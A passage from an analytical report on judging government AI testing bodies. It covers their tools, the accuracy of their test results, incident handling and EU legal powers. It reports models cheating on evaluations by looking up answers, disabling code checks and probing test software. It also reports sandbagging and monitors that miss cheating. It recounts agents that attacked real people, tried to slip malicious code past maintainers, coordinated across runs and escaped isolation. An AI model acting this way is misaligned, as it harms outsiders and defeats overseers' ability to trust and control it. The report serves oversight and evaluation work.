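The objection about confidential work is harder to answer. The UK AISI has tested models since November 2023, but its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out more than two years later. The institute also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Ministers and developers may have had many of these findings within days, just as the prime minister had the Zero Energy results before the public did. For such work, the delay measures the government's publication policy rather than how fast the testers work.

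A body could publish dates without publishing findings. For each model, it could list the day access began, the day the findings reached the developer, the day they reached ministers and the day, if any, they became public. Outsiders could then see a test that took five days but whose findings stayed secret, which the release-to-result delay leaves out. But the list would also reveal which models the body had seen, which the British government won't disclose for its own institute. Publishing the list once a year, with a six-month delay, would protect most commercial secrets and still provide enough dates to calculate a trend.

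## Inspect and other open testing tools

The UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024, and the US centre now runs its evaluations on it. Testing tools are unusual among the indicators because outsiders can download them and see how well they work. What they show about a testing body depends on how much of the work the software does, rather than its users.

### How Inspect runs a test

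*Inspect*, the documentation for AISI's testing framework, defines three parts that a tester supplies. The dataset is a table of tasks, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance on grading). The solver is the series of steps that produces the model's answer. The scorer compares the answer with the target. If the model has to act on a computer, Inspect also uses a sandbox, a sealed environment where the model's commands can't reach real systems. Inspect logs everything that happens.

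One of the documentation's examples tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Hannah and Noah are on a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry". Inspect handles the question like this:

1. It takes the question from the dataset and adds an instruction to reason step by step.
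2. It sends the prompt to the model and collects the answer.
3. It asks the model to criticise its own answer and improve it.
4. It gives the final answer and the target to a grading model, which decides whether they match. Simple text matching would struggle with an answer several sentences long.
5. It records the exchange and the grade in the log.

A tester who left out steps 1 and 3 might get a lower score from the same model on the same question. According to AISI's *Tutorial*, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester picks another model. Two models' scores may then also differ partly because one grades more leniently.

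The same tutorial includes a multi-step task from a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a hidden string of text (the flag) on a Linux computer:

1. Inspect starts a container, a small isolated computer system, and copies the files for the challenge into it.
2. It sends the model the challenge and describes two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python programs.
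3. The model replies with a command. Inspect runs the command in the container and sends the output back.
4. This repeats until the model submits a flag or the conversation reaches 30 messages.
5. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. The model can submit up to three times.
6. The log keeps the messages, commands, outputs and score.

The model and Inspect both run outside the container, and Inspect passes in the commands that the model requests, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. A model on a developer's server can therefore attack a simulated computer without touching the tester's own machines. This separation may not hold against every future model, and AISI is considering how to respond if an agent in a sandbox tries to attack Inspect's own code.

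A model may fail the flag task because it lacks the skill, refused, ran out of messages or had a broken tool. The score is the same in each case, so evaluators have to read the log to find the cause.

### What the institute has added since 2024

Inspect is now one of a family of tools:

| Released | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Inspect | Runs and scores evaluations |
| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | A collection of ready-made evaluations |
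| By December 2025 | Inspect Cyber | A standard way to build hacking tests |
| August 2025 | Sandboxing toolkit | Isolates the actions of AI agents |
| October 2025 | ControlArena | Runs experiments on controlling AI agents |
| By early 2026 | Inspect Scout | Searches logs for patterns |
| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | Explains the infrastructure around the tests |
| October 2026 | Transect | Shows how one long test run unfolded |

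The institute has also released optstop, the tool that decides when to stop repeating a test.

Several of these tools replace work that teams used to do separately. For example, teams building hacking tests often rewrote large amounts of setup code for every new benchmark, according to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. The sandboxing toolkit offers three kinds of environment, from simple groups of containers to full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Its protocol helps testers decide how tightly to restrict the model's tools and its access to the host machine and the network. Testers still make the decision, and in the incident AISI reported in August 2026, it had given the agents internet access to mirror what a real attacker would have.

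Inspect Scout is a tool for handling the large amount of text that tests produce. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a test. Many were dozens of pages long. If the average was 20 pages and a reader needed two minutes per page, reading them all would take one person 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

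Scout uses scanners, small programs that each look for one thing in every transcript, often by asking a language model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners for refusals, for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and for attempts to use unavailable tools. Scanners can be wrong, so AISI recommends checking some of their results against human judgement before relying on the rest.

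AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduced a tool of the same name on 7 October for examining runs too long for anyone to read in full. The tool divides a run into phases, shows them on one timeline with token use and other events, and links each label to the passage it is based on. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied it to a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. The main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the tokens.

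The labels showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little evidence of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A grade for the finished paper would not have revealed this. But language models assign the labels, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement among several judging models shows only that the labels are consistent. To find out whether the labels are correct, testers need to compare them with an expert's judgement.

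AISI's Engineering Playbook describes the infrastructure around the tests in five layers: the testing framework, the isolation of risky work, controlled connections to model providers, the platform that researchers work on, and supercomputing for the largest open-weight models. An organisation can copy the whole design or only one part. The playbook may be the most interesting release for judging maturity, because it records methods that could otherwise be lost when an engineer leaves. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute's own staff follow it.

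### Who uses the tools

Beaumont claimed in December 2025 that the institute had the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools, with users among governments, companies and academics. He gave no figures, and few governments publish such tools, so the claim may be true without being strong evidence of wide use. Evidence about particular users is more informative.

- **The US centre.** CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) calls Inspect the framework that the centre uses to run evaluations. This is strong evidence because it comes from the user.
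- **METR.** A member of its technical staff told AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR has built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code.
- **Apollo Research**, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, retired its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.
- **Other governments.** AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them.

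Apollo Research's decision to switch is the most persuasive of these, because it already had a working alternative and switching takes effort. The evidence on developers is the weakest. Beaumont's list includes companies, but the users AISI names in its accounts are testers, and none develops frontier models.

The US centre built its own transcript reviewer on Inspect, in which three language models score each transcript for signs of cheating against a written rubric. The centre also helped the British developers decide what Inspect Scout should do, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, and contributed to a joint paper on reading transcripts. These contributions suggest that it can do more than run ready-made tests.

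### Four measures of tooling

| Measure | Latest figure | How it can rise without any gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to Inspect | More than 240 (June 2026) | Many people make tiny corrections |
| Ready-made evaluations | More than 200, up from "dozens" in November 2024 | The collection takes in old or easy tests |
| Documented users | Three named organisations and an unknown number of governments | A brief trial counts as use |
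| Results reproduced by another body | Not among AISI's adoption figures | Bodies repeat only easy tests |

The number of contributors helps indicate whether a tool will last, because one with hundreds of contributors is less likely to be abandoned if a single team stops maintaining it. But AISI's figure may include its own engineers, and it counts someone who corrected a spelling mistake the same as someone who wrote a major feature.

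The early documentation credits the UK AI Security Institute alone with creating Inspect, but by November 2026 AISI's *Inspect* credited it jointly to the institute and Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created the tool. Shared maintenance is good for Inspect, which would probably survive a cut to the institute's budget. However, it makes Inspect weaker evidence of the institute's own skill, because part of that skill is now in another organisation.

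The number of ready-made evaluations at least doubled in about a year and a half, and may have grown much more, depending on what "dozens" meant. Many of these are popular public benchmarks, which tend to become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer show what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in a smaller set of difficult tasks. A government could therefore learn less from 200 tests than from ten hard ones, and a count of the tests that still separate the best models would be more useful than a count of all of them.

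Reproduced results are the most demanding measure and the hardest to find. Open tools make reproduction easier because a second body can use the same code, and it can do so in several ways:

- It can score the answers in an existing log again. A different result then points to the grading.
- It can run the same test on the same model with the same settings. A different result may also be due to chance, or to a change in the model.
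- It can build its own test of the same ability. Agreement is then much stronger evidence, but a disagreement is hard to explain.

### Joint tests between countries

The international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the obvious place to look for reproduced results. Its July 2025 exercise on AI agents aimed to improve methods, so its results can't be used to rank the countries that took part. The members apparently still had methods to settle a year later, since AISI's posts on the network's work in February and July 2026 both have "open questions" in their titles. The July post followed a meeting in Seoul.

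Two honest testers could get different results from the same Inspect task because they chose different settings. Suppose two bodies run the flag task on a model that has a 40% chance of being right each time it submits an answer. A body that allows one submission would record a 40% success rate, while one that allows three would record up to 78% (1 − 0.6³) if the submissions were independent. The model may repeat its mistake, which would make the gap smaller. Differences in message limits, instructions, grading models or the language of the tasks can have similar effects.

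Two bodies' scores can differ by chance even when their settings are identical. If each gives the same model 100 tasks once, and the model's true success rate is 50%, their scores could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points. Bodies that want to claim they have reproduced a result should therefore decide in advance how large a difference they will accept.

A joint report, such as the one on Kimi K3, gives one agreed conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the two bodies would have reached it separately. Independent results are better for checking this. The British and American bodies each evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The British body found that these models' hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the American centre also published its estimate in months, readers could compare the two directly.

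### Building tests or getting them from a company

The British institute built Zero Energy itself. For chemistry, the US centre instead worked with Scale AI, a company that builds testing infrastructure for public and private customers. They signed a cooperative research agreement, announced in February 2025, which lets a government agency and a company do research together. The resulting benchmark, DualChem, appeared in autumn 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

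DualChem has 600 questions on dual-use chemistry, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends, including how to design and make molecules. Experts selected the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are more ambiguous than the openly harmful requests in earlier benchmarks. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%.

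With 600 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The 17-point gap in scores between a typical model and the best ones is therefore too large to be due to chance. Two leading models would have to be about five points apart, or slightly less because both answer the same questions, before a reader could be confident that one was better. The margin is much wider on the 41-task benchmark behind the Kimi K3 result, at up to 15 points either way.

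Scale also found that models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The arrangement makes sense for a centre with perhaps five or six people per subject. If each question took four hours to write and check, 600 would take 2,400 hours, or 60 person-weeks. Scale brought experience in building tests, and the government chose chemistry as the subject and brought knowledge of the risks. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat this in any field the government cares about. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a body can indeed obtain more tests this way than its own staff could write.

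Relying on a company has drawbacks that a count of benchmarks doesn't show. The centre might lose the test if the partnership ended, unless it holds the questions and can run them without Scale. A company that also sells testing services to the private sector may have customers among the developers whose models it tests. Someone also has to interpret the 67% score. Accuracy on chemistry questions doesn't directly measure how much a novice could achieve with the model's help, which is what a security agency needs to know. Fenkell left the analysis and policy decisions to the government. The British institute has also sought tests from outside, offering bounties in November 2024 for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

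### Do open tools show capacity?

There is a good case for using open tools as an indicator of a testing body's capacity. Writing software that other experts choose over their own takes skill, which a body can't demonstrate through publicity alone. Open tools also spread capacity to other institutes, and small ones gain much more from ready-made software than large ones do.

Running a test and understanding the result require different skills. The review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and faults in the use of tools, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the transcripts show that it refused 15 others and that broken tools stopped it on five more. Its score is 60%, but it solved 75% of the 80 tasks it could properly attempt. The 75% may be too high, because the model may have refused the hardest tasks. Anyone who installs Inspect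 can get the 60% figure, but choosing between the two takes someone who knows the subject and has read the transcripts.

Two bodies could therefore use identical software and differ greatly in capacity. Evidence that a body can interpret its results is more useful for telling them apart than evidence that it has adopted a tool. Such evidence includes scanners that the body has checked against expert judgement, scores that it corrected after reading transcripts, and explanations of why models failed. The US centre's work on transcripts is evidence of this kind, even though it uses a British framework.

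Open tools also leave out some of a body's most valuable work. The institute keeps its most dangerous tasks private, and publishing any test can spoil it because developers may train later models on the answers. Fenkell gave this as the reason for not publishing DualChem's data. An institute that published all its tests would score very well on the count of shared evaluations but would soon have few tests it could trust.

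Outsiders can't easily judge private tests, but another government body could run them under a confidentiality agreement. The two bodies could then publish how closely their scores agreed without revealing the questions. This would give readers a reproduced result for the tests that matter most, which download counts and contributor lists can't provide.

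## Accuracy and security of the tests

Two testing bodies can agree on a score and both be wrong, for instance because a model found the same loophole in both tests. Counting tests gives wrong results the same weight as right ones and leaves out any harm the tests did to outsiders. On 21 July 2026 the UK AISI published evidence that models cheat in its cyber tests, and a week later it discovered that models under test had been acting against real people.

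### How a score can be too low or too high

When elicitation is weak, a test understates what a model can do, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A failure sets no upper bound, and even the lower bound is narrow, because testers can predict how a model will do on similar tasks but not how well its ability will carry over to a different setting.

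Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also lowers scores. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting it.

Cheating causes the opposite error. If a model finds the answer online, its success doesn't show that it could have solved the task. A score can therefore be wrong in both directions at once:

observed score = true score − successes lost to weak elicitation + successes gained by cheating

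Suppose a model can properly solve 60 of 100 tasks. It fails 15 of these because of weak elicitation and passes 10 of the other 40 by cheating. Its score of 55 is close to the correct score of 60, although 25 of the 100 results are wrong. A tester who corrected only for the cheating would report 45, which is further from the correct score.

### How the two bodies look for cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules, and that aims to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software in case it leaked the answer. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by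 Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more.

To find the cheating, the institute had a language model read the full record of each run and label any action that broke the rules. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A standard correction shows how much the missed cases can matter:

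true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the monitor caught 80% of the runs with cheating and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a flagged rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 16.6%. If it caught only half of the runs with cheating and wrongly flagged the same 1%, the true rate would be about 26.7%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a testing body should publish its monitor's error rates with the result.

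Cheaper methods of detecting cheating did not work well. When the institute asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Without such access, a testing body is less able to check its own results.

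The US centre had published similar work eight months earlier. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the centre in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. They searched the centre's old transcripts and calculated how often cheating had produced a successful result:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
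|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Found later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Disabled the checks that test the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

These are also lower bounds, but readers can't compare them with the British rates because the UK AISI counts attempts and the US centre counts successes. A model that breaks the rules and still fails adds only to the British figure.

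Even a small share of false successes can matter. If a model were scored as solving half of its CVE-Bench tasks, a rate of 4.8% would mean that about one success in ten was false. If it were scored as solving a fifth, almost one in four would be false. The gap between two leading models is often smaller than this error.

A tester who finds a false success can count it as a failure, drop the run, or close the loophole and run the task again. If a model solved 50 of 100 tasks but cheated on five of them, counting the five as failures gives 45% and dropping them gives 47.4%. Only rerunning them with the loopholes closed shows whether the model could have solved them properly, but this takes more work. Hamin and Edelman focus on prevention, advising evaluators to close loopholes, put clear rules in the prompt and agree for each benchmark on what an agent may use.

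The UK AISI relies on staff to check for cheating by reading transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though this covers only cheating that reviewers were able to notice. AISI also says that checking slows its work and may be hard to keep up if developers release models faster. Cheating can invalidate an evaluation in the worst case, and AISI names METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that was badly affected.

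### The incident of 25–28 July 2026

The cheating study also described a security alert. AISI had accidentally set up a cyber task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, and AISI tightened its security. Four days after AISI published this account, a more serious case began.

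According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
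|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the people responsible for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

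None of the other five models went out of bounds in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they would behave better than Mythos 5. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about nine. A model that goes out of bounds 28% of the time, more often than Mythos 5 did, would still have a 5% chance of staying in bounds in all nine.

The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Because of this security failure, a tester who treated the runs as separate trials would be too confident in the success rate.

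The dates show where the institute was slow and where it was fast:

- **25 July:** The unsanctioned activity began.
- **28 July, morning:** The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and the evaluation team began to review it within minutes.
- **Within an hour of the alert:** Staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.
- **4 August:** The institute published its report, after telling GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project.

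The agents were active for roughly three days and the institute needed one hour to stop them, so containment took little more than 1% of the time. Real-time monitoring of the runs might have cut the three days to minutes, whereas faster containment would have made almost no difference.

The institute gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for the task. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved.

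### Changes since the incident

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI reported on 1 October that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC:

1. **Internet access:** Cyber ranges now have finer network controls. Staff must justify internet access, which used to be the default for cyber tests.
2. **Monitoring:** The institute watches evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the scope.
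3. **Design:** Staff plan each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and check that the intended solution works.

AISI calls this the first phase and says that work remains. It resumed most of its evaluations, which implies that some were still on hold. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. It said it intended METR to carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. By 26 October, AISI's list of publications had no post devoted to the audit or the review.

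The design checks haven't removed every fault. When the institute published its Zero Energy results in December, it disclosed the setup error in the models' initial access. It may have built that range before it introduced the checks, but the error shows that testers still need to look for faults after a run.

Judging by the institute's follow-up research, controls on the test environment matter more than the wording of the prompt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

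The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person. Telling a model that someone is real differs from forbidding it to contact them, so this isn't quite a test of the missing instruction. But a body that relied on either would be taking a large risk. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

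Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Dismissing every such case would mean accepting the model's own explanation for its behaviour.

### Immature or mature?

The first argument that the institute is immature is that it had been warned. It had already seen a model use the open internet to attack its own systems, also after a fault in the task. In 2025 the US centre had advised evaluators to set clear rules in their prompts. In April 2026 the institute had published an experiment in which an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the organisation running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The institute had thought hard about what agents might learn or how they might break out, but in July they didn't need to break out, because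 it had given them internet access. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again".

However, the institute noticed the activity through its own monitoring, stopped it in an hour and disclosed it a week later. It published a technical report, 35 pages long according to Out-Law, and listed its own mistakes. The incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, which Out-Law says some commentators suspected, because GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the developer's own review of the runs. The disclosure may have harmed the institute less than it seems, though, since the government promised it more money that October.

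Each side is mostly right about a different part of the work. The institute was poor at preventing problems, because nobody had reassessed a standing rule as the models changed, but it responded to them well. Maturity means repeating work to a known standard, and in July the institute had no adequate standard for internet access in its most dangerous tests. It now has a better one, but one round of repairs isn't enough to tell whether the standard will hold up with new staff or the next generation of models.

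### Incidents at developers and contractors

The institute compares well with other organisations. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four, an evaluation partner had built the test, and the model had been told it had no internet access although a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, checked 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

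In the same month, OpenAI agents that had escaped an isolated evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

| Organisation | How the agents reached the internet | How the organisation found out | Approximate time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
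| UK AISI | The institute allowed it | Its own security monitoring | 3 days |
| OpenAI | Agents exploited an unknown software flaw | Investigation, after the victim's disclosure | 9 days |
| Anthropic (January case) | A configuration error | A later search of old transcripts | 7 months |

Three cases are too few for a ranking, and their circumstances differ. Giving runs internet access deliberately was worse than connecting them by accident, but it made the aftermath easier to handle, because the institute knew which runs had been exposed and could review all 122. Anthropic initially missed a set of transcripts because it didn't know the runs that produced them had internet access.

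The contractor Irregular, which ran the March study of token budgets with the institute, had a similar problem. In one of its tests for OpenAI, an environment that should have been isolated could reach the internet, and a fictional target had the same name as a real site, which the model attacked. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports Irregular's explanation that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one fault in one scenario. The commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator that finds a fault months later can tell each customer which of that customer's runs were affected. A government testing body should also be able to identify the affected runs, so that it knows which of its published results to correct.

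OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter response than the institute's. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the training environment. A testing body can't copy this completely, because a cyber test without the internet may understate what a real attacker could do with the model. But removing internet access also removes one way to cheat, which makes the results somewhat more accurate.

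### Indicators of accuracy and security

Six indicators follow from these cases:

| Indicator | UK AISI's record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | About three days | A body that never looks has no delay to report |
| Time to contain | Under an hour | It leaves out everything before the alert |
| Disclosure | Seven days after detection | The body decides what to disclose |
| Outside review | METR review intended, none listed by 26 October | The body may choose the reviewer and narrow the scope |
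| Written procedures | Sandboxing guidelines since August 2025 | Staff may not follow them |
| Published error corrections | Faults acknowledged in the incident report and in Zero Energy | More corrections can mean more errors or more honesty |

The number of incidents doesn't belong in the table, because a body can keep the count at zero by running only easy tests or by not searching its transcripts. Time to detect has a similar weakness, but a body can measure it without waiting for an accident. It could plant actions that are forbidden but harmless in its own runs, and record how many the monitors catch and how quickly. If they caught 19 of 20, the true detection rate would probably be between 75% and almost 100%, so a precise estimate would need many more than 20 planted actions.

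Outside review is scarce. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, and Anthropic also gave METR transcripts. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. METR also builds its tests on Inspect, so it is a knowledgeable reviewer of the British institute but not a fully independent one.

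At the end of August, METR (2026) also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, and its initial search found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its tests. METR took three to six months to disclose these incidents, while the institute took a week, but far less was at stake for the public in METR's case.

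Written procedures are easy for outsiders to check but also easy to overrate. The institute's sandboxing guidelines advised testers to fit the restrictions to each evaluation, yet a year later its cyber tests had open internet access as standard. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, tells organisations to work out in advance how agents could misuse tools and network access, to use credentials that expire quickly, and to test their emergency shutdown. The date and result of the last shutdown drill would be better evidence than a shutdown plan. Accreditation standards for laboratories similarly favour records of practice.

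Of the six indicators, only error corrections directly concern whether the results are right. For each evaluation, a body could publish the raw score, the score after review, and the number of runs it removed or repeated because of cheating or a fault. Readers could then examine the UK AISI's assurance that no cheating has inflated its results. A long series of evaluations with no corrections would be a reason for doubt, since every model in the institute's study tried to cheat.

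## Legal powers and influence on decisions

Even an accurate test has no effect unless someone acts on the result. A testing body can use legal power to order a developer to act, or influence to persuade the developer, a minister or a security agency. A body can have one without the other. Legal power is easier to check because anyone can read the law, whereas influence leaves few public records.

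### A ladder of powers

Legal powers over developers form a ladder of six rungs. In early December 2026 the three main bodies stood on it as follows:

| Power | EU AI Office | Has the EU used it? | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require information | Yes, Article 91 | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |
| Require access to a model | Yes, Article 92 | No public sign of it | No | No |
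| Require changes | Yes, Article 93 | No public sign of it | No | No |
| Restrict release | Yes, Article 93 | No public sign of it | No | No |
| Fine | Yes, Article 101 | No public sign of it | No | No |

The British and American bodies rank lowest on legal powers because they depend on voluntary agreements for everything they get from developers. The US centre's duties are also weakly worded. The Institute for Progress points out that the AI Action Plan uses the word "should" for what agencies are to do, which doesn't bind them. According to Transformer, neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to the centre.

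The ladder shows what a body could get from a developer that refused to cooperate. It doesn't cover what developers provide voluntarily. Both bodies have had access to models with the safeguards switched off, which the EU AI Office is not known to have had. A body's rung can also differ from its government's. The US centre can't restrict a release, but its parent, the Commerce Department, did so in 2026 using export controls.

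### What the AI Act allows

The Act gives the Commission, which includes the AI Office, four groups of powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

1. **Information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance.
2. **Access.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models). It must first consult the AI Board, where member states sit. The Commission can then request access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it.
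3. **Measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* covers requests to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. **Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum of 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first three articles speak of "requests", but Article 101 allows a fine for refusing any of them, which makes them requirements in practice.

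The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level, 3% of turnover is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags when a company grows fast. If turnover rose from €10 billion one year to €30 billion the next, the maximum fine would be €300 million, or 1% of current turnover.

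These powers are also slow to use. The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase. The four articles do not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a recall is little use once a developer has published the weights.

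Under this procedure, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction or recall needs only to be "necessary and appropriate" under the text, but the Commission would struggle to defend a recall in court if it had not tested the model.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

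The office sent developers of advanced models one set of requests about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent more than 30 companies another set about copyright and training data, topics that have little to do with testing. Counting all binding requests would therefore make the office look far more active in safety than it was.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves unclear whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, the Act distinguishes, for some AI systems, between simple requests, which a company may ignore, and formal decisions. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and says the provider "shall supply" the information. The letters therefore probably belong on the second rung.

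Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that all the companies that received the safety questions had replied by 9 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the summer's attacks by agents under test. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

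Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Companies must report serious incidents to the office, but she said the reports they had sent did not give a complete picture. She suspected that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which would make the office's legal right to information less useful.

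The next step would be a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies by January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far, which means it had not yet evaluated either company's models under Article 92.

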